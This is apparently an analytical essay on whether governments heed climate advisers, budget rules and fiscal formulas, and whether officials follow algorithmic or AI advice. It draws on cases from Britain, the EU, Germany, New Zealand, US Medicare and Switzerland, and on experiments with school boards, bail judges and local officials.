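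Since 2006, American law has barred the regional councils that manage fishing in federal waters from setting catch limits above the level their scientific committees recommend. In 2013 New England's council cut the limit for cod in the Gulf of Maine by 77 percent, despite furious opposition from the ports. The cod have still not recovered, perhaps because the cut came late and the water has warmed. Politicians can also get around the law. In 2017 the Commerce Department extended the recreational season for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42, and acknowledged that this would delay the stock's recovery.

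A European body that set catch limits would have an advantage over most schemes for binding governments, because it could set a total without reopening the dispute over shares. EU countries have divided most of their limits by fixed percentages since 1983. But the body could not bind Norway, Britain or Russia. It would also have to decide how much income from haddock is worth giving up to protect cod, which is partly a question of fairness between harbours, and the people who lost income would know it from the first year.

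The EU's treaties give ministers the power to set catch limits, so transferring it would probably require a treaty change that every member state accepted. Each minister would have to give up the yearly meeting where they can secure extra fish for their own ports.

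## Do governments keep climate advisers and budget rules once they become costly?

Fisheries ministers who exceed the catch limits that ICES recommends still ask for its advice the next year. But a government can also weaken its adviser. If the hypothetical minister set up her independent carbon tax body and disliked its first rate, she could ask parliament to take back the body's power before it set another. Judging climate advisers and budget rules therefore requires tracking, over years, what they recommended or required, what the government did, and which powers they had left.

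Governments have responded in three ways. Some followed the advice. Others accepted the target but loosened the means, by dropping or diluting the measures that would have met it. Others weakened the adviser, by narrowing its job, abolishing it or repealing the rule. Ten cases, as they stood in late 2026, compare like this:

| Adviser or rule | What it asked for | Who would pay, and when | Response | Powers now |
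|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | An 87% cut in emissions by 2040 | Households and airlines, mostly in the 2030s | Followed on the target, loosened the means | Intact, but the Conservatives promise to repeal the law behind it |
| EU climate advisory board | A cut of 90–95% by 2040, all of it inside the EU | Households and industry, mostly in the 2030s | Loosened: 90%, with up to 5 points bought abroad | Intact |
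| Germany's Expert Council on Climate Issues | Emergency measures when a sector exceeded its yearly limit | Drivers, at once | Loosened: single sectors no longer trigger action | Council intact, rule weaker |
| New Zealand's Climate Change Commission | A 35–47% cut in farm methane by 2050 | Farmers, within a few years | Weakened, after a rejection | Ministers have moved to narrow its job |
| French citizens' climate convention | 149 measures | Drivers, airlines and shareholders, within a few years | Loosened: about a fifth enacted in full | Disbanded, as planned |
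| Medicare formula for doctors' fees | Lower fees when spending outran a target | Doctors, the next year | Weakened, after 17 overrides | None: Congress repealed it in 2015 |
| Medicare payment board | Savings when spending grew too fast | Drug firms, doctors and later hospitals | Weakened before it had a member | None: Congress abolished it in 2018 |
| EU recommendations to member states | Reforms of taxes, pensions and labour markets | Particular groups, often before an election | Loosened: about a quarter largely carried out | Intact, with weak penalties |
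| Medicare's 2% cut | 2% less for nearly every provider | All providers alike, every year | Followed, with a break in the pandemic | Intact |
| Swiss debt brake | Spending in line with revenue over time | Whomever parliament chooses | Followed | Intact |

When the cost falls and who bears it seem to explain much of the difference in how governments responded. They tended to comply when the cost fell after the next election or was thinly spread. They kept the target but loosened the measures for meeting it when households, drivers or airlines would have paid within a few years. They weakened the adviser when the cost fell on an organised group they needed, such as farmers or doctors. Ten selected cases can't prove a rule, and changes of government make this pattern harder to establish, because a new party may reject the goal as well as the cost.

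### A target for 2040

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to cap the country's emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, an independent panel of experts, recommends each cap. Ministers can choose another figure but must publish their reasons. In February 2025 the committee advised cutting emissions to 87 percent below their 1990 level by 2040, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025). Miliband (2026), then the energy secretary, told parliament on 2 June 2026 that the government agreed, and proposed a cap of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042.

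Meeting that cap would mean electric cars, less meat and dairy, and heat pumps instead of new boilers, according to Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*. The House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to regret the order, citing higher energy costs and smaller herds, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The vote had no legal effect, and the House of Commons approved the cap the next day by 329 votes to 93.

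Britain set the cap at exactly the figure its adviser recommended. But the country must hold at least two general elections before the cap applies in 2038, and few of the ministers who accepted it are likely to be in office then.

Britain's promise for 2030 is a better test, because the date is close. In December 2020 Boris Johnson's government promised to cut emissions by at least 68 percent, as the Climate Change Committee had advised. The committee's *Progress in reducing emissions 2026 report to Parliament* (2026) finds that the present government's plan would cut emissions by only 65 percent. The committee expects a cut of 60 percent when it counts only measures that are credible or carry modest risks. The government accepted the 2038 cap in the same month the committee published these figures.

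The caps have still restrained ministers. Britain met the first three, with some help from the recession after 2008, and is well on track for the fourth. When the government adopted the fourth cap in 2011, George Osborne, the finance minister, secured a review of it because he feared it would hurt industry. The law allowed the government to change the cap only if circumstances had changed significantly and the committee had first given advice. The committee found no such change, and in 2014 the government left the cap alone.

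### Keeping the target and loosening the means

Accepting a national target is easier for a minister than banning gas boilers, because the target doesn't upset any particular voter. In June 2026 the Climate Change Committee scored the government's progress on 43 priority recommendations from the year before. It found good progress on 8, moderate progress on 13, insufficient progress on 17 and none on 4, and said it was too early to judge the remaining one. Renewable power, which consumers pay for over many years through their bills, did well. There was no progress on heating in public buildings, and the government was closing the fund that had paid for it.

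The courts can make a British government publish a credible climate plan, but ministers decide what goes in it. The High Court ruled the previous plan unlawful in 2024 because it lacked evidence that the policies would meet the targets. The replacement, published in October 2025, ruled out a ban on gas boilers and left out a tax on frequent flyers, according to The Independent's *Government doubles down on green ambition*.

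Britain's transport department asked the government's climate advisory committee about a third runway at Heathrow. In September 2026 the committee replied that the government could not expand the airport without making airlines deal with their emissions. "Those conditions do not exist today," said its chair, Nigel Topping. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his finance minister continued to support the runway for the sake of growth, according to The Straits Times' *Heathrow Airport expansion at odds with Britain’s climate goals* (2026).

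In November Burnham told the UN climate summit that Britain was committed to net zero by 2050, meaning it would by then remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The Week's *Are Burnham’s climate credentials up to scratch?* compares that speech with his decision to allow drilling at the Jackdaw gas field and a budget that cut home insulation. In March a committee of MPs had warned that contradictory choices make net zero look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation", according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

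The European Union rejected its scientific advisers' advice not to count foreign emissions cuts toward its 2040 climate target. The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, a group of 15 scientists created by a 2021 law, recommended in 2023 that the EU cut its net emissions to between 90 and 95 percent below the 1990 level by 2040. In June 2025 the board advised against counting cuts that the EU pays for in other countries. The European Commission then proposed a 90 percent cut, with up to 3 percentage points coming from foreign carbon credits. Ministers raised this limit to 5 points in November, and the law adopted in early 2026 kept it. The law also delayed a carbon price on heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028.

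The board advised the EU to cut its domestic emissions to at most 10% of their 1990 level by 2040. The law allows 15%, provided that cuts abroad make up the other 5 percentage points. Domestic emissions had fallen by about 37% by 2023, so the board's advice meant cutting at least another 53 points at home, and the law requires another 48. By the measure used for fishing quotas, ministers accepted about 90% of the advised cut, a far larger share than Baltic ministers accepted for cod. But Baltic ministers were setting limits for the next year, while the EU's target is for 2040 and governments could still miss it.

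The credits may also overstate the emissions cuts behind them. In 2016 the German research group Öko-Institut judged that 85 percent of the projects it studied in an earlier United Nations credit scheme were unlikely to have cut emissions by as much as claimed.

Germany changed a climate rule that was about to inconvenience drivers. A 2019 law set a yearly emissions limit for each sector of the economy. A ministry whose sector exceeded its limit had three months to propose an emergency programme, which the Expert Council on Climate Issues then assessed. Transport exceeded its limit in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the council declined to examine one of the transport ministry's programmes in detail because it found the programme too weak. In April 2024 the transport minister, Volker Wissing, warned that obeying the law could mean banning driving at weekends, and the Bundestag voted to change it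 later that month. The government now has to act only when forecast emissions for all sectors together exceed the combined limit two years in a row. Germany kept its 2030 target and the council.

After the yellow vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron of France asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to work out a fair way to cut emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030. He promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to voters in a referendum or straight into regulations. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days he rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a 4 percent levy on large dividends.

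Other proposals became law in weaker form. The citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the threshold at two and a half hours, which ended three routes. They also wanted a tax on new cars heavier than 1.4 tonnes, and the government initially set the threshold at 1.8 tonnes.

How many of the proposals became law depends on how much dilution one accepts. In March 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10 percent of them unchanged. In a count published in 2024, Alina Averchenkova and colleagues at the London School of Economics found that France had carried out 20 percent in full, or about 30 proposals, and another 51 percent partly or through an alternative. The citizens reconvened and gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work, which an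 AI adviser would not have done.

A government can reject an adviser's recommended policy and still pursue the target by other means. The Climate Change Committee welcomes alternatives to its own policies if they cut emissions by as much. An AI system could give a minister twenty such alternatives in an afternoon, with the emissions cuts calculated, so she could keep gas boilers and make up the difference somewhere less painful. That might help a minister who wants to meet the target. But the committee also found many areas where ministers had neither followed its recommendation nor proposed an alternative, and more options would not have changed that.

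### Farmers and New Zealand's commission

In 2019 New Zealand set up a Climate Change Commission modelled on Britain's committee, with the support of both main parties. About half the country's emissions come from farming, much of them methane from cattle and sheep. The law required farm methane to fall 24 to 47 percent below its 2017 level by 2050. In December 2024 the commission advised raising the minimum cut to 35 percent.

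The government was led by Christopher Luxon's National Party, which draws much of its support from farmers. It had meanwhile asked a separate panel only how far methane emissions would have to fall for New Zealand's herds to cause no more warming than they did in 2017. The panel's answer was a cut of 14 to 24 percent. In October 2025 the government adopted that range as its target and ruled out a tax on farm methane.

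The commission had advised raising the lower end of the range by 11 points, from 24 to 35 percent. Ministers instead lowered it by 10 points, to 14 percent. The share of the advised change they made was therefore −10 ÷ 11, or about −0.9.

Both panels may have answered their questions correctly. When ministers wrote the second panel's question, they decided how much warming the country's farms would be allowed to keep causing, which is a choice about fairness. The hypothetical minister could reword her question to an AI adviser in the same way, without appointing a panel.

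In November 2025 ministers announced that the commission would stop advising on emissions reduction plans, which set out the policies for meeting each five-year cap, but would keep monitoring progress. In July 2026 the climate minister, Simon Watts, introduced a bill to streamline "complex and overlapping requirements" in the climate act, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms climate change act to improve risk planning* (2026). ACT, one of National's coalition partners, has revived its policy of abolishing the commission, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACT policy to disestablish Climate Change Commission revived*.

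Ministers' choice of which part of the job to remove supports the idea that advisers get into trouble when their advice identifies losers. A recommended price on farm methane gives every farmer a reason to complain to their member of parliament, while a recommended total for 2050 singles out nobody. Cost may not be the whole explanation, though. *Luxon's Three Years of War on the Climate 2023-2026* (Norman, 2026), a timeline for the campaign group Greenpeace, dates the coalition's first moves against climate policy to within days of its taking office, a year before the commission gave its advice on methane.

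Britain's committee has kept all its powers, but it has lost the cross-party support that protected it. Almost every MP backed the act in 2008, and in 2019 a Conservative government raised the act's goal to net zero. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to scrap the act, saying that Labour's climate laws had "loaded us with costs" (The Independent, *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation in favour of ‘cheap’ energy*). Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right, has promised to drop the net zero targets. 85 Conservatives and 6 Reform members voted against the 2038 cap, and no member of either party voted for it (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026).

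A backbench bill to repeal the act reached parliament by September 2026, but such bills rarely become law without the government's help. Around the same time, the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie planned to ask the Commons to abolish both the act and the committee, but dropped the idea the night before. The Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings writes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that he may have withdrawn only because he had just joined his party's front bench. An opposition party risks little by promising repeal. No British government has yet tried it, though an ordinary majority in parliament would be enough.

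### Two ways to cut doctors' pay

In 1997 the US Congress wrote a formula that is the closest precedent for a machine that gives ministers an unwelcome number. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors a fee for each service. The formula set a yearly target for total spending on those services, and the target rose with prices, the number of patients and the growth of the economy. Fees fell the next year if spending exceeded the target and rose if it stayed below, without anyone having to vote for the change.

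In its first years the formula mostly raised fees, so doctors had little reason to complain. In 2002 it cut them by about 5 percent. Congress let that cut stand, then blocked further cuts for more than a decade by passing 17 temporary overrides.

The overrides made the formula harder to obey because the skipped cuts accumulated. Suppose the formula calls for a 4 percent cut every year, and Congress freezes a 100-dollar fee for five years. When the freeze ends, the fee drops to about 78 dollars (100 × 0.96⁶), as if all six cuts had been made. Congress then faces a 22-dollar cut instead of the 4-dollar cut it could have accepted in the first year. By 2015 the real formula required a cut of about 21 percent. That April Congress repealed the formula by 392 votes to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

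The formula partly worked, because although members of Congress would not cut doctors' fees, it made them look for savings elsewhere. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, calculated in 2014 that Congress had paid for nearly all the overrides with such savings, many of them in health care.

Congress accepted another automatic cut to the same programme. In April 2013 Medicare began paying nearly every provider 2 percent less than it otherwise would. Congress suspended the cut during the pandemic, then restored it and extended it into the 2030s. Doctors lose money under this rule too, but the cut is small, it does not grow when Congress delays it, and hospitals and insurers bear it as well. Congress also counts the savings towards the cost of other laws, so it would have to find that money elsewhere if it ended the cut.

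The Medicare payment board lost its powers without ever having cost anyone money. Obamacare, the 2010 health reform, provided for 15 experts to propose savings whenever Medicare spending per patient grew too fast. Their proposals would take effect unless Congress found equal savings another way. Congress had also tried to make the board hard to abolish. A resolution to end it needed three fifths of both houses, and members could introduce one only in January 2017.

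Medicare spending never grew fast enough to trigger the Independent Payment Advisory Board, and President Obama never nominated a member. Drug companies, doctors and hospitals still campaigned against it. Congress missed the deadline for the special resolution that the original law required for repeal, but abolished the board anyway in February 2018 with a few lines in an ordinary budget law. It could do this because a later Congress can repeal what an earlier one enacted.

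The base-closure commissions had a similar default and survived long enough to close bases. But each commission produced one list and disbanded, while the payment board would have kept proposing cuts indefinitely, so health-care companies had more to gain by getting it abolished. A permanent AI adviser whose advice took effect by default would be more like the payment board.

### Budget rules that held

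Switzerland has kept its debt brake since 2003. The rule caps federal spending at revenue multiplied by the ratio of the economy's normal size to its actual size. With revenue of 80 billion francs, the government may spend about 81.6 billion if the economy is 2 percent smaller than normal, but only about 78.4 billion if it is 2 percent larger. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019. The government borrowed heavily during the pandemic under an emergency clause, and parliament gave it until 2035 to repay the money.

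Switzerland's debt brake has survived partly because voters put it in the constitution in 2001, with 85 percent in favour, so only another referendum can remove it. The formula also limits total spending but lets parliament decide who gets less. Farmers and army officers who want more money have to argue with each other, and none of them gains much by attacking the rule. Medicare's fee formula in the United States put all the cuts on doctors, which gave them a strong reason to oppose it.

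Germany's stricter version also held for years and contributed to the fall of a government. It limits federal borrowing, apart from the effects of a recession, to 0.35 percent of national income. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving 60 billion euros of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. The three governing parties then fought over the budget shortfall until their coalition collapsed a year later. In March 2025 parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to exempt most defence spending from the limit and to borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure. A constitutional rule can outlast many ministers who dislike it, but Germany changed its rule when most parties agreed that it had become too restrictive.

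These cases suggest that an AI system's advice on a carbon target would last longer if it set the total and let politicians decide how to divide the burden. That would suit a minister who wants to keep her autonomy, and it fits the philosophers' view that elected people should decide who loses. The minister would also keep control of the fuel discount.

### Recommendations that governments make to one another

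Since 2011 the EU has sent each member state yearly recommendations on taxes, pensions, labour markets and public finances. The Commission drafts them and the member states' ministers adopt them. They are closer to social sustainability than fish quotas are, because they cover who gets a pension and at what age, or whether parents can find childcare. A government that ignores its recommendations usually risks only a poor report the next year.

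In 2020, the European Court of Auditors used the Commission's own grades for 2011 to 2018 to examine how far member states had carried out the recommendations. They had carried out about 26 percent fully or substantially. They had made "some progress" on about 44 percent, a grade a government can earn with a law that only partly deals with the problem. They had done little or nothing about the remaining 30 percent.

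The low rate is less surprising because ministers approve these recommendations together each summer. A finance minister loses nothing by advising other countries to raise their pension ages, and she can accept similar advice without acting on it. The Commission has tended to find more progress on banking reform than on widening the tax base, which usually means ending somebody's exemption. But the banking reforms followed a financial crisis that had frightened governments, which may explain some of the difference.

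From 2021 the EU's pandemic recovery fund tied money to the advice. It paid governments in instalments, only after they had met agreed milestones, many of which came from earlier recommendations. Governments had until the end of August 2026 to meet the last of these. Spain reformed its labour market and pensions to qualify. Such reforms are weak evidence of deference, since a government may simply want the money, but they do show that a government will accept advice it had put off for years when someone else covers part of the loss.

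### Approving the advice line by line

Governments can also change advice before it is published. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reports that run to thousands of pages, each with a short summary for policymakers. Scientists draft the summary, then delegates from the panel's member governments go through it line by line and must agree on every sentence by consensus. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments find it much easier to delete a finding than to insert a false one.

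Delegates can delete findings that would embarrass a government. Robert Stavins, an American economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 IPCC report, complained publicly that delegates had cut about three quarters of his section of the summary. Delegates at the same meeting removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income that might have weakened some governments' position in treaty talks. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

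In exchange, the governments find it harder to reject what remains. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the approved summary becomes an official view of climate change, which governments usually don't dispute when they negotiate under the UN climate convention. Disputing it would mean contradicting a text they had approved themselves. But in December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN summit "welcome" a report on 1.5 degrees of warming whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel.

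AI could expose this kind of editing, because anyone can now ask a language model to summarise the full report and compare the result with the official summary. Buck and colleagues imagine four futures as thought experiments, not predictions. In one, people come to trust AI summaries more than human ones. Groups with an agenda could then produce rival "shadow versions" from the same research, and readers, including the hypothetical minister, could choose the one they prefer. An AI system's summary might include everything the delegates had cut, but she could reject it without contradicting anything her government had signed.

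## Do officials change their decisions when an algorithm or a study advises it?

Nobody can be sure what fisheries ministers or the US Congress would have done without the advice they received. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving advice to some officials and not others, or by changing who it appears to come from, and comparing the decisions. But hardly any of the people in their experiments stood to lose anything by following the advice, so the results are better evidence about trust, habit and prejudice than about whether officials would give up privilege.

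### Dutch school boards

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments that tested 2,854 Dutch people for automation bias and selective adherence. Each participant imagined sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had.

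The lowest score never went to the teacher with the worst written assessment, so anyone who let the lowest-scoring teacher go was following the score despite other evidence. If participants did this more often when the score came from the algorithm than when it came from the consultants, that would be a sign of automation bias.

| Share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
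|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher had a Dutch surname | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher had a Moroccan surname | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The citizens followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants, and the small differences could easily be chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants. None of this looks like automation bias. The researchers described the scores as 95 percent accurate, yet about nine in ten participants let go a teacher other than the one the scores pointed to, usually the one the personnel officer had criticised. They seem to have trusted a colleague's paragraph more than a number. A current AI system could also write such a paragraph, so its advice might be taken more seriously than these scores were.

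The last two rows of the table show the tests for selective adherence, which leave out participants who were not of Dutch descent. The researchers gave some participants a low-scoring teacher called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Citizens were more likely to follow the score against her than against a teacher with a Dutch surname, but the result is borderline: chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 times in 100. The difference was 1 point when the score came from the algorithm and nearly 7 when it came from consultants, but the sample was too small to establish that the algorithm made people less prejudiced.

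The civil servants, by contrast, were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They took the survey in February 2021, a month after the scandal over the tax authority's childcare benefits algorithm had brought down the Dutch government. A third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were about as willing to follow the algorithm as the consultants were. The scandal may have taught officials to be careful, though nobody knows how long such caution lasts, or they may have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned body.

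The participants had nothing to lose, because the board and the teachers were fictional. The experiment also found that citizens followed the score more readily when it matched a stereotype, whereas people expect leaders to follow advice selectively out of self-interest. A minister who needs money from haulage firms may reject advice that would hurt them, even without any prejudice about the firms.

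### Officials and newer AI systems

Research outside government suggests that automation bias may depend on what people have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did realistic work found much weaker bias or none. The reviewers suspect that many participants had no reason to check the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the tool's design and how accountable people are for their decisions.

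Officials at work do seem to check what an AI gives them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The model drafted follow-up questions for claimants and their former employers. Each official worked with it in some weeks and without it in others, in an initially random order. All eight said they found it important to edit the drafts. Editing took up the time the drafts saved, so officials finished only 4 seconds faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers who did not know which questions came from the model saw no clear difference in quality.

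This is mild evidence against the fear that officials would sign whatever a system drafts, but the Colorado officials had only about ten claims a week in the trial and no backlog, while the official in the earlier example had 60 files a day. They also had nothing at stake, because the office had decided all the claims long before. In only 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions 54 percent of the time and the office's original questions 31 percent of the time. An overworked official who signed the model's drafts without reading them might therefore have served claimants better than the office had, which would make the habit harder to argue against.

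*How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* reports a survey experiment in which 538 public managers gave equal weight to AI and human advice about hiring. They may have given the AI more weight when the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is illegal, possibly because they thought its advice would help them defend against a complaint. The managers had nothing to lose in the survey, but in real hiring they could face such a complaint, and following the AI would then be the safe choice.

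*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, who were training to be US Army officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of the trials that tested for it, and the cadets did so less often. The researchers think that military training and exposure to AI may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. The public got 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

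The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine. But they risked nothing, and someone could check the aircraft's correct identity. A minister deciding whether to give up her power over the carbon tax would have something to lose and no correct answer that someone could check.

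Burlacu's *GenAI* reports an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between summaries of scientific evidence. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli et al., 2025) registered the design, in which each policymaker made eight choices with an imaginary budget. A summary by AI alone could arrive in a day for 250 euros, while one by experts took at least two weeks and cost at least 1,000. The policymakers were strongly averse to summaries by AI alone, even after the researchers allowed for the savings. They liked AI with expert review best, ahead of experts alone, and accepted AI more readily if someone had tested it against human experts. So an AI's advice may reach ministers with expert approval. That would make it harder to ignore, but it would also let ministers choose the experts.

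### Proven improvements that cities left unused

If officials follow machines about as readily as they follow people, their response to human advice helps predict their response to an AI's. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, follows up 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities, working with a team of behavioural scientists, tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities went on to use the tested version in only 27 percent of cases.

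The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes a city kept. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city was already sending. Cities kept about 67 percent of those changes and about 12 percent of the ones that had required a new message. A city that already mails a reminder about unpaid bills will send it again next year with the better wording, but someone has to decide to send a new letter.

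No official lost money, votes or status by adopting a better letter, so reluctance to give up privilege can't explain these results. Some of the changes had not worked, and officials sensibly dropped those, but inertia seems to account for much of the rest. This complicates the argument that leaders refuse advice because it would hurt them, since a city that ignores 85 percent of such advice might have ignored 73 percent of it even if it had been harmless to them.

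The advice came from human researchers, but an AI system's recommendations would have to pass through the same offices. Inertia could help the system's advice as well as hinder it. A new policy recommended in a report takes effect only if an official acts, while a default setting in the software that drafts next year's budget stays in place unless an official objects. People who fear that governments will drift into obeying AI could fairly cite the 67 percent as evidence.

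Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues found a better response among Brazilian mayors. Their *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities in total. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after hearing them. In the other, the researchers invited a random group of mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. One to two years later, the invited mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points, or about a third, more likely than the others to be sending such letters.

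That is a large effect for one short meeting, and it suggests that governments sometimes do lack knowledge. But a reminder letter costs little and brings in revenue, which mayors want. Asking mayors to send a letter ending the largest landowner's tax exemption would have better tested whether they will act on evidence against their own interests.

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 people in US local government pairs of invented programmes on housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing, some of which faced political opposition, and asked which they would recommend. The programmes varied at random on 15 features. A programme with a large effect was 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than one with no effect. Favourable politics, such as a supportive council, added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics. Evidence from a randomised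 experiment added only 2.2 points compared with reports from focus groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

Taken at face value, the answers suggest that these officials would recommend an effective programme that the council opposed over a useless one that it liked. But the council was imaginary, so they risked nothing by angering it. Only 2.5 percent of the respondents held elected office, and only 0.7 percent of the people invited took part. The finding on presentation is probably more robust. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the researchers expressed that effect as a percentage change than when they used some other measures. An AI system could therefore influence a decision through the measure it chose, without saying anything false.

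### Politicians reading unwelcome figures

Elected politicians are harder to recruit than officials, but Danish researchers have persuaded many to take surveys. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to read simple tables, such as one showing how satisfied parents were with two schools. Some politicians saw neutral labels, while others saw that one provider was public and the other private.

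The politicians in the study read figures less accurately when the correct answer went against their views on public and private services. Suppose that 80 of 100 parents are satisfied with one school and 120 of 200 with another. The first school has the better rate, 80 percent against 60, although the second has more satisfied parents. A politician who favours private schools is more likely to get this right if the first school is private.

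The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome politicians' prior views, but those views had more influence when the tables held more evidence. Christensen and Donald Moynihan tried another remedy in *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (2024), requiring people to justify their evaluations. This made politicians rely more on their existing attitudes and less on the information, and they were more resistant to such remedies than members of the public.

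These politicians had no money or votes at stake, only a belief about who runs services better. An error of this kind should be at least as common when the figures threaten a minister's donors, although nobody has measured that. It should also be much the same whether a statistician or an AI system supplies the figures. An AI adviser might do harm by answering resistance with more evidence, and so might a rule requiring ministers to explain each departure from its advice. Politicians are practised at justifying their decisions, and an AI system could draft the explanations for them.

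Publishing the advice can still influence a decision, because campaigners can use it to put pressure on ministers even if ministers get no better at reading evidence. This may have happened with Britain's levy on sugary drinks.

### Judges, who can lose an election

Judges are the best-studied officials who regularly receive an algorithm's advice on real cases and may suffer consequences for following it. In many American courts, a formula scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider these scores and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason.

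Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). More defendants went free at first, but within a few years the increase had almost disappeared. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. The Dutch citizens showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

Kentucky elects its judges. If a judge releases a man who then kills someone, her opponent can use the case in a campaign advertisement, but nobody will know if she detains a man who would have done nothing wrong. Following advice to release is therefore politically riskier for her than following advice to detain, and the judges' move away from release is what one would expect if they responded to that risk. Stevenson's comparison was not an experiment, however, and judges may also have lost interest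 in the scores or distrusted them.

Fear of blame can make officials follow an algorithm's advice, but the episode shows that it can push a judge away from that advice just as strongly, because a score is a poor defence when the victim's family is on television. Hauliers who go bankrupt after losing their fuel discount would be similarly visible, but the households that the money kept warm would not.

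Judges could be right to override the scores, since they see the defendant and may notice things the formula leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this for bail decisions and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, so the extra information sometimes helps, but it can't justify most of the overrides. The accuracy figures don't show whether the judges who did worse were protecting themselves or were overconfident.

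Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomized whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score in each of nearly 1,900 cases (*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, 2023). Seeing the score changed the decisions very little. Only one judge took part, so the trial can't establish how judges in general behave. It does show the value of knowing what a judge would have decided without the score, which a rate of agreement can't reveal.

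### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have given elected politicians sound AI advice, some of it against their own interests, and recorded what they then did in office. Local councils would be a good place to run one, because there are thousands of them and they pass real budgets.

Each council would first give the researchers its draft budget, to show what it planned before it received any advice. Half the councils, chosen at random, would then receive a recommendation that took no privilege from their leaders, such as merging two grant forms. The other half would receive one that did, such as ending a discount for firms that support the ruling party. The two recommendations would need to save similar sums and take similar work, or a difference in how councils responded might not be due to privilege. Within each half, the researchers would truthfully tell some councils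 that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from human experts. A year later they would compare the budgets with the drafts.

Suppose councils followed 27 percent of the recommendations that left their privileges and power intact, the rate at which US cities adopted tested messages, and 17 percent of those that reduced them. A trial would need about 270 councils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Testing whether AI closed that gap would take more than 2,000 councils in total, about as many municipalities as took part in the Brazilian experiments. A trial that large would be expensive but possible.

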